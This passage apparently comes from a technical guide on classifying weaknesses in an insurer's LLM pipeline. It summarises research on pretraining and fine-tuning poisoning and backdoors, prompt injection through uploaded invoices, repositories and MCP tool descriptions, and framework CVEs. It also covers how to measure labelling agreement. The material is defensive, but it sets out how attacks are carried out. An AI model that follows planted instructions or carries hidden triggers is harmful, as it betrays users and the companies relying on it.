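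Three papers from 2026 extend this work without repeating the experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning could make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model ran the program for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

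That 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and success fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Souly and colleagues found a much stronger effect with only 250 documents, but they tested whether the model produced gibberish at the end of pretraining. The insurer's entry should therefore not say that 250 documents are enough to make an agent misbehave.

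The evidence on model size also conflicts. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate for the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival and then trained them on clean instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different training, so the insurer can't tell from these results whether a larger model would be safer.

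Graf and colleagues also estimated how often comments planted on websites would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived developers' quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they did not post anything on live sites. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites older research showing that someone could poison 0.01% of a large public collection of captioned images for about $60.

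An ordinary quality test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how a model's general quality declines as the poisoned share of its data grows, but at larger shares than an attacker planting a backdoor would need. For the insurer, limits on the tool connection are more dependable than tests of the model, because they work whatever the trigger is.

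### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The insurer has more control over its fine-tuning examples, which come from past claims. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API.

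A fraudster's false claims may therefore have the same effect however many honest claims the insurer adds. Limiting how many examples can come from one customer, garage or claims handler would be more useful than collecting more data, though an attacker with many accounts could evade the limit. However, Souly and colleagues controlled both the questions and the answers in their poisoned examples, whereas a fraudster writes only the claim and the insurer's staff decide whether to pay it. A dishonest claims handler could do more damage because they also control the decision. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that there is less research on how feasible it is to poison fine-tuning data in practice than on how feasible it is to poison the web.

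### Shared vector databases and embeddings

A vector database stores and searches embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of stored passages. Several companies, or several customers of one company, may share such a database. If the software doesn't restrict each search to passages that the person searching may read, it can return someone else's text because it is close in meaning to the question.

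Login checks don't prevent this, because the stranger's text can reach a user with a valid account. OWASP has warned, SC Media reports, that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even with authentication in place. Sixteen of the attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues deal mainly with extracting private information from retrieval systems. Some of the methods test whether a particular document is in the store, while others use repeated questions to recover as much unknown text as possible.

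SC Media describes embedding inversion as the reconstruction of the original data from its vector representation. An attacker who obtains only the embeddings, perhaps from a backup, might recover some of the original text. The weakness is that the company protects the embeddings less carefully than the text. The company can fix this by giving both the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates.

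Neither weakness matters much while the insurer's index contains only published policy wordings, so the insurer can mark both entries "not applicable" until someone proposes adding customers' letters.

### Backdoors and altered model files

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger. The gibberish and the downloaded program in the experiments above were both backdoors. In the insurer's scheme, a backdoor belongs in the attack field rather than the weakness field, because an attacker leaves it behind after exploiting a weakness. The attack field uses NIST's label NISTAML.023 for planting a backdoor through training data.

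An attacker who can change the model file doesn't need to poison any data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests a method that writes the backdoor directly into the parameters. The weakness in that case is that the company deploys a model or adapter without checking where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. If the file also runs harmful code when loaded, that is a separate flaw and belongs with the entries for frameworks.

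The insurer can record a file's hash when it approves the file and check that the hash still matches each time the serving software loads the file. This detects later changes, but a model that already had a backdoor when the insurer downloaded it would pass. Testing can't rule out a backdoor either. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since those that Hubinger and others planted through fine-tuning in an earlier experiment, from 2024, survived later safety training.

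### Memorised training data

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Natanzi and Tang write that this is most likely for text that is rare, duplicated or over-represented. They cite an experiment from 2021, which is older than the evidence on poisoning. Moia and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned on a company's own data can reproduce that data too. The insurer's adapter was trained on past claims, so a customer who asks the right question might receive details of someone else's accident.

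The weakness is that the training examples contain personal details the adapter doesn't need. The insurer can remove names, policy numbers and duplicate claims before training. It can also add an invented claim with a unique number to the examples and later check whether the model can complete that number. Natanzi and Tang list such "canary tests" among the defences. A completed number shows that the model memorises single examples, but the model may have memorised other examples even if it can't complete this one.

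Testers should record the source of each leak rather than file every leak under memorisation, because, as Natanzi and Tang stress, leaks from parameters, retrieval stores and logs need different repairs. Removing names from the training examples, for instance, would not stop the tool connection from fetching a stranger's claim. Moia and colleagues mention an incident in which ChatGPT exposed users' names, e-mail addresses and payment details. They attribute it to problems in open-source software the service depended on, so the insurer would classify it as a framework finding in its taxonomy.

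### Copying a model through its API

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers, without needing the parameter file. The copy could let a competitor benefit from the insurer's work on its adapter, or let a fraudster practise attacks without the insurer noticing. Natanzi and Tang include extraction among the typical attacks by someone who can send many queries. That supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many questions it would take to make a useful copy of a claims assistant.

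The web chat and the staff API answer any number of questions from one account. This weakness also lets an attacker run up the insurer's costs, which OWASP lists under unbounded consumption. The insurer needs only one entry, with two possible attack labels, because the same limit on queries helps against both attacks.

Model extraction (NISTAML.031) appears only in the predictive AI half of the index by Vassilev and colleagues, although the attack also applies to language models, so a mapper may overlook the matching NIST number. The insurer can use the number if it notes this difference in scope.

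### When the company only rents a model

Some of these entries do not apply to a company that sends its requests to a supplier's model and trains nothing itself. Others still apply, but only the supplier can fix them. The insurer in the example does its own training and also uses a supplier's hosted model as a fallback, so the last column applies to the fallback model.

| Entry | Evidence discussed above | If the company only rents a hosted model |
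|---|---|---|
| W-01: Retrieval store accepts unchecked text | Laboratory | Stays if the company uses RAG |
| W-02: Fine-tuning examples come from unchecked sources | Laboratory | Falls away, unless the company fine-tunes through the supplier's API |
| W-03: Pretraining data of unknown origin | Laboratory and simulation | Danger remains, but only the supplier can act |
| W-04: Shared vector database does not separate customers | Published warning and research on extraction | Stays if the company uses such a database |
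| W-05: Embeddings have weaker protection than the text | Published warning | Stays if the company or a supplier stores embeddings of its documents |
| W-06: Unverified model file or adapter | Laboratory | Danger remains, but only the supplier can act |
| W-07: Unnecessary personal details in training examples | Laboratory, from 2021 | Falls away for the company's data, unless the supplier trains on it |
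| W-08: No limit on queries | Published description | Copying is mainly the supplier's concern, but the company still needs a limit to control costs |

The insurer has no incidents of its own under these entries and has not searched public records for others. For W-03 and W-06, it can ask the supplier how it screens training data and protects its model files. For W-07, the contract should state whether the supplier may train on customers' conversations. The insurer can't mark that entry "not applicable" without knowing this.

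### Where a poisoned adapter belongs

If the insurer discovers that its adapter approves any repair by one garage, the published catalogues don't make clear whether this is a data, model or supply-chain finding. OWASP includes adapters under supply chain (LLM04:2026), but according to Invicti its entry on data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) now covers "fine-tuning subversion". NIST's index puts model poisoning under supply chain attacks and data poisoning under availability and integrity, although the same document's chapter on supply chain attacks discusses both.

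The insurer can choose the entry by asking what it would have to change. If someone submitted false claims that became training examples, the finding goes under W-02, and the component is past claims. If an intruder replaced the finished adapter, or an engineer downloaded a doctored one from a stranger, the finding goes under W-06, and the component is the adapter. "Supply chain" describes how the attack arrived, so it is an attack label for the downloaded adapter and doesn't need its own entry.

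To find out which of these happened, the team can compare the adapter's hash with the one recorded at the end of training. If they differ, someone changed or replaced the file. If they match, the training examples are the most likely cause. This test works only if the intruder couldn't have changed the recorded hash. All the insurer's engineers can write to its experiment-tracking software, so a hash stored there would be weak evidence.

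The insurer should take the adapter out of service without waiting for the answer. Going back to the previous version is safe only if the team checks the claims that version was trained on, because they may already have included the false ones.

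## Entries for frameworks and interfaces

The software that loads and connects models has flaws of its own, and the insurer can look them up more easily than poisoned data because many have CVE numbers. Most of the framework cases below date from 2023 and 2024, and the makers have since changed the software. They are still useful as history, because newer programs contain the same types of mistake. Four entries cover these types:

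| Entry | Weakness | Usual name | CWE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-09 | A file name from outside can lead outside the intended folder | Path traversal | CWE-22 |
| W-10 | The server fetches files from any address a caller supplies | Server-side request forgery | CWE-918 |
| W-11 | Loading a file or message can run code in it | Unsafe deserialisation | CWE-502 |
| W-12 | The service doesn't check who is asking and what they may do now | Missing or incorrect access control | CWE-306, CWE-862, CWE-863 |

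### Files and addresses from outside

TorchServe runs models built with PyTorch, a widely used library for training them. To add a model, an engineer can upload an archive, which TorchServe unpacks into a folder. Versions before 0.9.0 did not check the file names inside the archive, so an attacker could choose a name that placed a file anywhere TorchServe had permission to write. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48299*, this could help an attacker hide harmful code in a public model that companies download. The developers fixed the flaw by checking each path before unpacking.

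Such checks are easy to get wrong. MLflow, an experiment-tracking program, had a flaw that let attackers delete files outside its folder by encoding the path. Wang and colleagues report that the developers patched it, but the new version decoded paths twice, so a different encoding got past the check. The repair for W-09 is to work out the final location before comparing it with the permitted folder.

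TorchServe could also fetch a model from a web address, which exposed it to server-side request forgery. In this attack, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address they choose. The usual danger is that the server can reach internal systems that outsiders can't, but here the downloaded file was also dangerous. MITRE's *TorchServe Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023) explains that the default settings let outsiders trigger downloads and write files to the server's disk. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker could use this to make the server run a malicious model. The flaw has a severity score of 10 out of 10.

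An update removed the path traversal but not the second flaw. Version 0.8.2 only warns users who have kept the default, and they still have to list the permitted addresses themselves. A tester who finds version 0.8.1 on the insurer's servers should therefore record two vulnerabilities, and the one under W-10 should stay open until someone has checked the list of permitted addresses.

The home page for PyTorch's TorchServe says that the project is no longer actively maintained and that no security patches are planned. By default, TorchServe's last releases require an access token and don't let callers control models through the API. However, the page's example commands for starting an LLM turn off the token requirement. An engineer may have copied one of these commands, so testers need to check a server's settings as well as its version.

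### Model files that run code

Serialising an object means converting it from a program's memory into a file or message, and deserialising it means rebuilding it later. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that run while the program rebuilds the object. Loading a model in that format can therefore run code written by a stranger.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using and fine-tuning models, had a function that used pickle to load checkpoints, which are states of a model saved during training. NVD's *CVE-2024-3568* (2024) describes an attack in which someone tricks an engineer into loading a seemingly harmless checkpoint, and the attacker's code runs on the engineer's machine. At the insurer, that machine could probably also read the past claims.

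A file format that can store only numbers prevents this, but a model usually comes with other files. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in how the chat program Lollms handled a chat template, a small file that formats a conversation for a model. Lollms took the template from a remote source and processed it with software that could run code. W-11 should therefore cover every file in a model's download.

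The hash check for W-06, the entry for unverified model files, doesn't fix W-11. If a file already contained harmful code when the insurer approved it, the hash will match and the code will run.

### Services that trust the wrong caller

When several computers train one model, PyTorch lets one computer send another a serialised request to run a function. A bug report claimed that a malicious request could run any code on the main computer. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) records that the flaw entered the CVE register on 20 March 2025 with a score of 9.8, and that the organisation that had issued the number rejected it 12 days later. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804*, it was rejected because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". A similar report on PyTorch is still in the register, but Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* records that several parties dispute it because the behaviour is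 intended. Wang and colleagues wrote before the rejection and treat CVE-2024-7804 as valid, so a company that copied their examples would include a rejected entry.

The insurer can have a vulnerability here even if PyTorch doesn't. The feature is reasonable if only trusted computers can send requests, which isn't the case if the insurer trains its adapter on several machines that any laptop in the office can reach. The finding belongs under W-12 because the repair is to restrict who can send requests. It doesn't need a CVE number.

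Many frameworks rely on a similar assumption. Wang and colleagues write that developers often expect people to run their software in a secure local environment, but many users put it on open networks without access controls. They cite ShadowRay, an attack campaign against AI systems, which researchers reported in 2024. The 2026 Langflow flaw also fits W-12 because attackers didn't have to log in.

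Lunary, a platform for monitoring LLM applications, required an access token but didn't check whether its owner still belonged to the organisation. NVD's *CVE-2024-1741* (2024) reports that removed members could still use an old token to read, change and delete the organisation's prompt templates. Such templates can contain the developer's instructions to the model, which a former employee could then edit directly, without prompt injection. Wang and colleagues report another Lunary flaw that let users edit a different organisation's prompts by changing or omitting an identifier in the request.

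Wang and colleagues file the old-token flaw under privilege management, while cert.dk's *CVE-2024-1741* (2024) files it under incorrect authorisation. The insurer doesn't have to choose, because W-12 covers both. Either way, the insurer's developers would make the software check the person's current permissions at every request.

### Eight entries for interfaces

The entries for interfaces bring the insurer's total to 20. The three causes of excessive agency have separate entries (W-16 to W-18).

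| Entry | Weakness | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| W-13 | Untrusted text in prompts | Keep outsiders' text away from models that can act |
| W-14 | Hidden context contains secrets, or a rule depends on it alone | Move the secret or rule into ordinary software |
| W-15 | Software runs or displays text from a model or tool without checking it | Check or convert the text first |
| W-16 | A tool has functions that the task doesn't need | Remove them |
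| W-17 | A tool has wider access than the current user | Limit it to what that user may see and change |
| W-18 | Actions with serious effects need no approval | Ask a person to confirm them |
| W-19 | One request can cause unlimited work | Limit length, steps and time |
| W-20 | The pipeline accepts tool servers and their descriptions unchecked | Approve each one and block changes |

### Prompt injection

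W-13 is the entry for the weakness that prompt injection exploits:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | W-13 |
| Definition | Untrusted text in prompts: the pipeline gives a model text from outsiders together with the developers' instructions, and the model may follow either |
| Scope | Includes typed messages, uploads and text that tools return. Excludes documents planted in the policy index (W-01) and tool descriptions (W-20) |
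| Affected components | Customer uploads, orchestration library, web chat, staff API, tool connection |
| Conditions for exploitation | The attacker gets text into the prompt. The model follows it. The model can then do or reveal something that the attacker could not do or learn directly |
| Consequence | Depends on the model's tools and data, from a misleading answer to the disclosure of a customer's file |
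| Evidence | Published flaws: GitLab and Microsoft 365 Copilot, both 2025. Incidents: the invoice with the hidden line, and few in public records |
| Mapped catalogue entries | CWE-1427 and LLM01:2026 (both overlap). Attack labels: NISTAML.018 for direct and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection |

The insurer can do little about the first two conditions, but the third depends on its own design. Tricking the assistant into opening a stranger's claim is recorded as a vulnerability, but using the same trick to get a poem is not, because the customer gains nothing that matters.

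Direct prompt injection does limited damage if the assistant can do only what the user is already allowed to do, though the insurer could still face a dispute over an answer it never meant to give. Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous because the attacker's instruction arrives in somebody else's session. A garage that hides an instruction in an invoice has no access to the insurer's records, but the customer who uploads the invoice does, and the assistant acts with the customer's access. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person.

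Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP, like David C, advises companies to limit what the model can do once an attack succeeds, which addresses the third condition. A filter for suspicious wording can stop careless attempts, but adding one isn't enough reason for the insurer to close a finding.

Prompt injection tops OWASP's 2026 list, but OWASP acknowledges that it would not have made the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the numbers would also be low if the attacks were rare. Labelling could also lower the count, since people may file an attack that began with prompt injection under the damage it caused.

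### Exposure of hidden context

The model's hidden context includes the developers' instructions, descriptions of its tools and the results of earlier lookups. The model can repeat, translate or summarise any of it, so a filter that blocks exact copies of the instructions will miss a translation.

Suppose the insurer instructs the model to accept repair bills under £500 without photographs. A fraudster who learns this can submit bills for £490. The model may reveal the limit even if it is told to keep it secret. Having ordinary software compare the bill with the limit, and tell the model only whether photographs are necessary, keeps the limit out of the text the model could reveal. The fraudster could still discover it by trying different amounts, so the insurer might also check a random sample of small bills.

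Lookup results can also reveal too much. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) discusses excessive data exposure, in which a web API sends more information than the receiving program needs. If a customer asks for a claim's status and the tool returns the whole record, the handler's private notes and a suspicion of fraud enter the hidden context. The tool should return only the status. The insurer would file this case under W-17 because the fix is to the tool's access. It would use W-14 for secrets and rules that its own developers put in the prompt.

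### Permissions, approvals and limits

The insurer's tool connection logs in to the claims records with one account that can open every claim, so the claims system can't identify the customer a request concerns. To repair this under W-17, the developers have to send the customer's identity from the login session with each request.

Permissions that look reasonable separately may also be unsafe in combination. *MCP-38*, a taxonomy of threats to tool connections (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), describes a case from early 2025 involving GitHub, a site where developers store code. A malicious file in a public repository redirected a developer's assistant, which then used a second tool to extract data from private repositories. The developer may well have wanted the assistant to read both kinds of repository, but not while it was following a stranger's instructions. The paper describes this as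 a real attack but names no victim, and its source is a security advisory. The insurer's evidence field should list the case as "reported" until somebody has read the advisory.

Asking a person to approve each action (W-18) helps only if that person reads the request. Shen and colleagues list "consent fatigue" among the threats to agents, since people who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought. The insurer could require approval for e-mails to a new address and let routine confirmations go out without it.

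Resource exhaustion needs W-19 as well as W-08, the earlier entry for missing limits on queries. OWASP advises companies to limit how many requests one source can make in a given time. Such a quota does little against a single request that causes a lot of work, such as a huge upload or a question that makes the agent call the same tool over and over. The web team can set the quota, but the developers of the orchestration library have to limit the input's length and the number of tool calls. Singh and colleagues link this risk to two CWE entries, one for uncontrolled resource consumption and one for excessive iteration.

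### When output attacks the next component

Singh and colleagues object that much research treats the model as the attacker's final target. In a web application, the model often passes the attack on to other software. Three flaws in open-source programs show how an attack can go through the model to reach a database, a program that runs code, and a web page.

LangChain had a component that let people question a database in ordinary language. The model turned each question into a query in Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j database, and LangChain ran the query. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-8309*, someone who manipulated the model with a prompt could read other customers' data, change records or delete everything. MITRE's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024) refers to SQL in its title rather than Cypher, but the mistake is much the same in both languages.

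LlamaIndex, another library for connecting models to data, had a component that answered questions about tables. The model wrote a short Python program, and the library ran it on the company's server. An attacker who could influence the program could take over the server. OSV's *llama-index vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) lists versions up to 0.7.13 as affected by this flaw, CVE-2023-39662. The developers then blocked programs that contained certain patterns, but Wang and colleagues report that harmful programs could avoid those patterns, which led to a second CVE entry.

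Lollms displayed the model's output on a web page. Browsers treat some character sequences as code, so the page has to convert those characters into a form that the browser only displays. Lollms didn't do this adequately. An attacker could make the model produce an answer containing a script, which would run in the browser of whoever read the answer (CVE-2024-1602). At the insurer, that reader could be a claims handler logged in to the staff system.

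Converting the characters solves the problem in Lollms because an answer on a web page never needs to run. It can't solve the problems in LangChain and LlamaIndex, because they are meant to run what the model writes and a harmful query can have exactly the same form as a legitimate one. A developer can sometimes avoid free-form commands. For example, the insurer's model could choose "claim status" from a list of five permitted lookups, and ordinary software would then write the query.

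### Tool connections and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for linking models to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and Shen and colleagues report that several major coding assistants now support it. The application that contains the model connects to one or more MCP servers, and each server then supplies a name, a description and an input format for every tool it offers. The model reads these and decides which tool to use, and the server carries out the request.

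The descriptions are free text, and the protocol doesn't check what they contain, so a server's owner can use them to give the model instructions. Suppose the insurer connects its assistant to a supplier's server that looks up the prices of car parts. The supplier could use the description to instruct the model to include the customer's full claim in every request. It would then receive personal data without having access to the claims records.

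The supplier can also change the description after the insurer has approved it. To repair W-20, the application should store the approved version and refuse to connect if the description has changed. The supplier could still change what its server does with the data it receives, so the insurer should also block any request that contains more than the name of a part.

The clearest recent MCP case is an ordinary software flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects a user's computer to remote MCP servers. During login, the server tells the package which address to use for authorisation. Shen and colleagues report that a malicious server could supply an address that caused the package to run commands on the user's computer (CVE-2025-6514). They report hundreds of thousands of affected developer environments, but this probably counts installations with the flaw, since they don't describe an attack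 that used it.

Shen and colleagues argue that no single entry in an existing framework adequately describes this flaw. CWE's entry for command injection comes close, however, because the attack doesn't depend on a language model malfunctioning. In the insurer's own list, W-15 covers text from both models and servers because the repair is the same. If it covered only text from models, it would exclude mcp-remote.

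### Finding the primary cause

The LangChain flaw could go under W-13 because the model followed an attacker's text, under W-15 because LangChain ran the query unchecked, or under W-17 because the database account could read and delete everything. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) files it under injection in general, CWE-74, and Enginsight's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) under SQL injection, CWE-89. Both labels point to the unchecked query.

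*CVE-2024-8309* from Red Hat, which sells business software built on open-source code, rates the flaw as low, partly because LangChain's documentation tells users to restrict access to the database. An attacker also needs a place to enter text, which not every installation offers. Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) lists Red Hat's score of 4.9 beside NVD's 9.8. Red Hat's reasoning holds only for companies that followed the documentation, since the warning doesn't restrict access by itself.

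To settle such cases, the insurer can ask of each weakness whether repairing it alone would have prevented the harm, whatever words the attacker had used. If the answer is yes for only one weakness, that weakness is the primary cause and the others are contributing causes. If the answer is yes for several, the primary cause is the one closest to the harm. If it is yes for none, the team has probably overlooked a weakness or combined two events.

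Suppose the insurer let customers question the claims database through a component like LangChain's, and one of them obtained everybody's claims:

| Weakness | If the insurer had repaired only this one | Role |
|---|---|---|
| W-13, untrusted text in prompts | Different wording might still have worked, and customers have to be able to type questions | Contributing cause |
| W-15, unchecked output | A filter could have blocked deletions, but a request for a stranger's claim looks like any other request | Contributing cause |
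| W-17, access wider than the user's | The database would have returned only this customer's claims, whatever the query | Primary cause |

A filter that checks whose claims each query requests would be a permission check in a less reliable place than the database. It would have to interpret every query the model might write, whereas the database can check the records it is about to return.

The answer is different for Lollms, where the primary cause is W-15. Converting the characters would have stopped the script, while nobody can sensibly reduce a claims handler's access enough to make a script in their browser harmless. For LlamaIndex, the insurer could run the model's programs in an isolated environment that contains only the table in question and has no network connection, so the primary cause is the lack of such limits (W-17). If the insurer didn't need the feature at all, W-16 would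 be the better choice, and the repair would be to remove the feature.

The primary cause for the invoice with the hidden line is W-17, because a dishonest customer could still have received the stranger's file even if the tool connection could write only to the customer's own address. If the garage had instead requested the file of the customer who uploaded the invoice, the primary cause would be W-16, the tool's ability to write to any address. The insurer keeps the linked vulnerability records in both cases, because the primary cause only determines where the event appears in the yearly count.

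Hossain and colleagues attribute the insecurity of agents to weak isolation between parts, which lets a flaw in one layer spread to others. This is a reason to record the contributing causes too. A record with only the primary cause would omit how the flaw spread, and the insurer would lose the chance to block it in a second place.

### The cost to comparisons

The main objection to this rule is that it makes counts harder to compare. The primary cause depends on how a company has built its pipeline, so two companies with the same version of LangChain may file the same attack differently. LangChain's developers can't restrict their users' databases, so their natural fix is to check the query. The insurer's figures would also differ from those in public databases, where the flaw counts as injection.

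The primary causes can mislead people within the company as well. In this invented example, the insurer has recorded ten events in a year:

| Weakness | Events in which it was the primary cause | Events in which it played any part |
|---|---|---|
| W-13, untrusted text in prompts | 0 | 9 |
| W-15, unchecked output | 3 | 6 |
| W-16, unneeded functions | 2 | 4 |
| W-17, access wider than the user's | 5 | 7 |

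The primary causes add up to ten, the number of events. Prompt injection played a part in nine of them, but a manager who saw only the primary-cause column might conclude that it was no problem. The other column shows its role, but those numbers add up to 26, so nobody should report that total as the number of events. The insurer needs to publish both columns with a note on what each one counts.

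Counting each event under the earliest weakness in the chain would make the counts more consistent, because two testers could usually agree on where an attack began. But nearly every event in the example would then fall under W-13, the weakness the insurer is least able to remove, and the counts would be little help in deciding what to repair.

For comparisons with other companies, the insurer can copy the CWE number from the public record into its field for mapped entries. This helps only partly, because the LangChain flaw already has two different numbers and OSV lists two for the LlamaIndex flaw. For its own yearly comparisons, the insurer should also record in one sentence why it chose each primary cause. The choice rests on a judgement about a repair that nobody has made yet. Once the developers have made the repair, a tester can repeat the attack to check the judgement.

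## Testing the categories on recorded vulnerabilities

The insurer's twenty entries come from published catalogues, research papers and its own reasoning about repairs. Nobody has yet checked whether two testers would file the same finding under the same entry, or how many real findings fit no entry. Both checks need recorded cases. Wang and colleagues built the categories in their study of LLM software from such records, and a company can copy much of their method on a smaller scale.

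### From 4,157 reports to 529 vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues started with popular, actively maintained LLM projects on GitHub. After removing tutorials, books and other irrelevant results, they had 567 projects. They collected reports from the CVE register, GitHub's advisory database, four security companies and huntr, a platform that pays outsiders for finding flaws in AI software. This gave them 4,157 reports. They discarded those from before 2023, those about unrelated software and duplicates, which left 597. (Their table of these steps has a slip: the row for GitHub's database subtracts to zero but shows 92 reports kept.)

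Two of the researchers then labelled the reports by hand, recording the affected stage of the pipeline, the root cause, the impact, the state of the repair and whether the flaw had come back. They dropped 68 reports that were irrelevant or had too little detail to analyse, leaving 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects. The insurer can't drop its own findings for lack of detail, so it would mark such cases "not yet known".

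The labelling began with a pilot on a random 10% of the reports, or about 60. Each of the two researchers read the descriptions, repairs, developers' discussions and demonstrations of the attacks, wrote a short phrase for each root cause, and grouped the phrases into categories without consulting the other. A third researcher arbitrated when they disagreed. Their agreement in the pilot, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65. They held a training session, revised the definitions and independently labelled another 10%. Kappa rose to 0.91 and stayed above 0.8 as they labelled the rest.

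Using new reports for the second test mattered because the researchers might have remembered the agreed answers to the old ones. But the same two people wrote and tested the categories. Someone working only from the written definitions, as a company's testers usually will, might have agreed with the researchers less often.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who choose categories at random will sometimes choose the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Call the share of findings on which they agree p_o, and the share on which they would agree by chance p_e. Perfect agreement is 1, so the most they can achieve beyond chance is 1 − p_e. What they actually achieve beyond chance is p_o − p_e. Kappa is the second amount as a fraction of the first:

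κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two testers each put 30% of findings in one category, 30% in another, and 20% in each of two more. The probability that both choose the first category by chance is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Adding the probabilities for all four categories gives p_e = 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. If the testers agree on 74% of findings, kappa is (0.74 − 0.26) / 0.74 ≈ 0.65. If they agree on 93%, it is 0.67 / 0.74 ≈ 0.91. With these shares, the improvement Wang and colleagues reported would mean that the testers went from disagreeing on about one finding in four to one in fourteen.

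The same 93% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.61 if both testers put 90% of findings in one category and 10% in another, because p_e is then 0.82. A company should therefore record both the plain percentage and kappa.

Hossain and colleagues did this for the vulnerability labels in their survey of agents. Their two reviewers agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. If the 13 types had been used equally often, chance agreement would have been about 8%, so most of the labels must have fallen into a few types.

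A small sample can also make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy of AI failures, because an outside engineer agreed with the author on all 20 incidents in the test. With so few incidents, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 86%. The engineer also marked several incidents as borderline. In two of these, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and both raters chose the category for the legal consequences over the one for the model's error. Unless the definitions specify that choice, another rater may choose differently.

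### Finding two definitions that overlap

Kappa measures how much testers disagree, but not which entries they disagree on. The insurer can find those by counting every pair of choices in a table. In this invented example, two testers have classified 100 findings using four of the insurer's entries, in the same proportions as in the calculation above. The rows show tester A's choices and the columns tester B's.

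| | W-12, access control | W-17, tool's access too wide | W-13, untrusted text in prompts | W-15, unchecked output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W-12** | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **W-17** | 10 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| **W-13** | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| **W-15** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17 |

The testers agree on the 74 findings along the diagonal. Of the 26 disagreements, 20 are between W-12 and W-17. The two overlap because a tool connection that fetches any claim on request fits both.

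The testers disagreed equally often in both directions, which suggests that the definitions are unclear. If tester A had always chosen W-12 and tester B always W-17, each might have been following a different rule, which they could have explained when asked. Without such a pattern, the insurer has to write a rule, for example that W-17 applies when the request comes through a model's tool and W-12 when a person or program calls the service directly. If the rule settled 19 of the 20 cases, agreement would rise to 93%.

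Merging the two entries would have nearly the same effect on the figures. The testers would agree on 94 findings and kappa would be about 0.89. However, the insurer would lose a distinction that its developers use, because they repair one kind of vulnerability in the tool and the other in the service's own login and permission checks.

### What the 529 vulnerabilities were

Wang and colleagues found 50.3% of the vulnerabilities in the application layer, 42.7% in the model layer and 7.0% in the data layer. Front ends and finished applications had 210 vulnerabilities, software for logging and managing models had 124, training frameworks had 67, and plugins and external tools had four. The experiment tracker MLflow alone had 44, which is a good reason for the insurer to examine its own MLflow installation.

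The root causes allow a rough test of the insurer's entries. The last column below is the insurer's own attempt to place each group.

| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Share | Insurer's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper control of a resource, such as a file, address or memory | 242 | 45.7% | Mostly W-09, W-10, W-11 and W-19 |
| Improper neutralisation, which lets outside text act as code or commands | 133 | 25.1% | W-15, but only in part |
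| Improper access control | 65 | 12.3% | W-12 |
| Errors in calculation or in handling exceptions | 14 | 2.6% | None |
| Others | 75 | 14.2% | Not known |

Wang and colleagues report inconsistent counts for "Others", giving 75 in the text but 80 in their table. With 75, the five groups add up to 529. But the table's counts for individual CWE numbers reach 529 only with 80, because they add up to 226 for resource control and 76 for access control. The four named groups rank in the same order either way.

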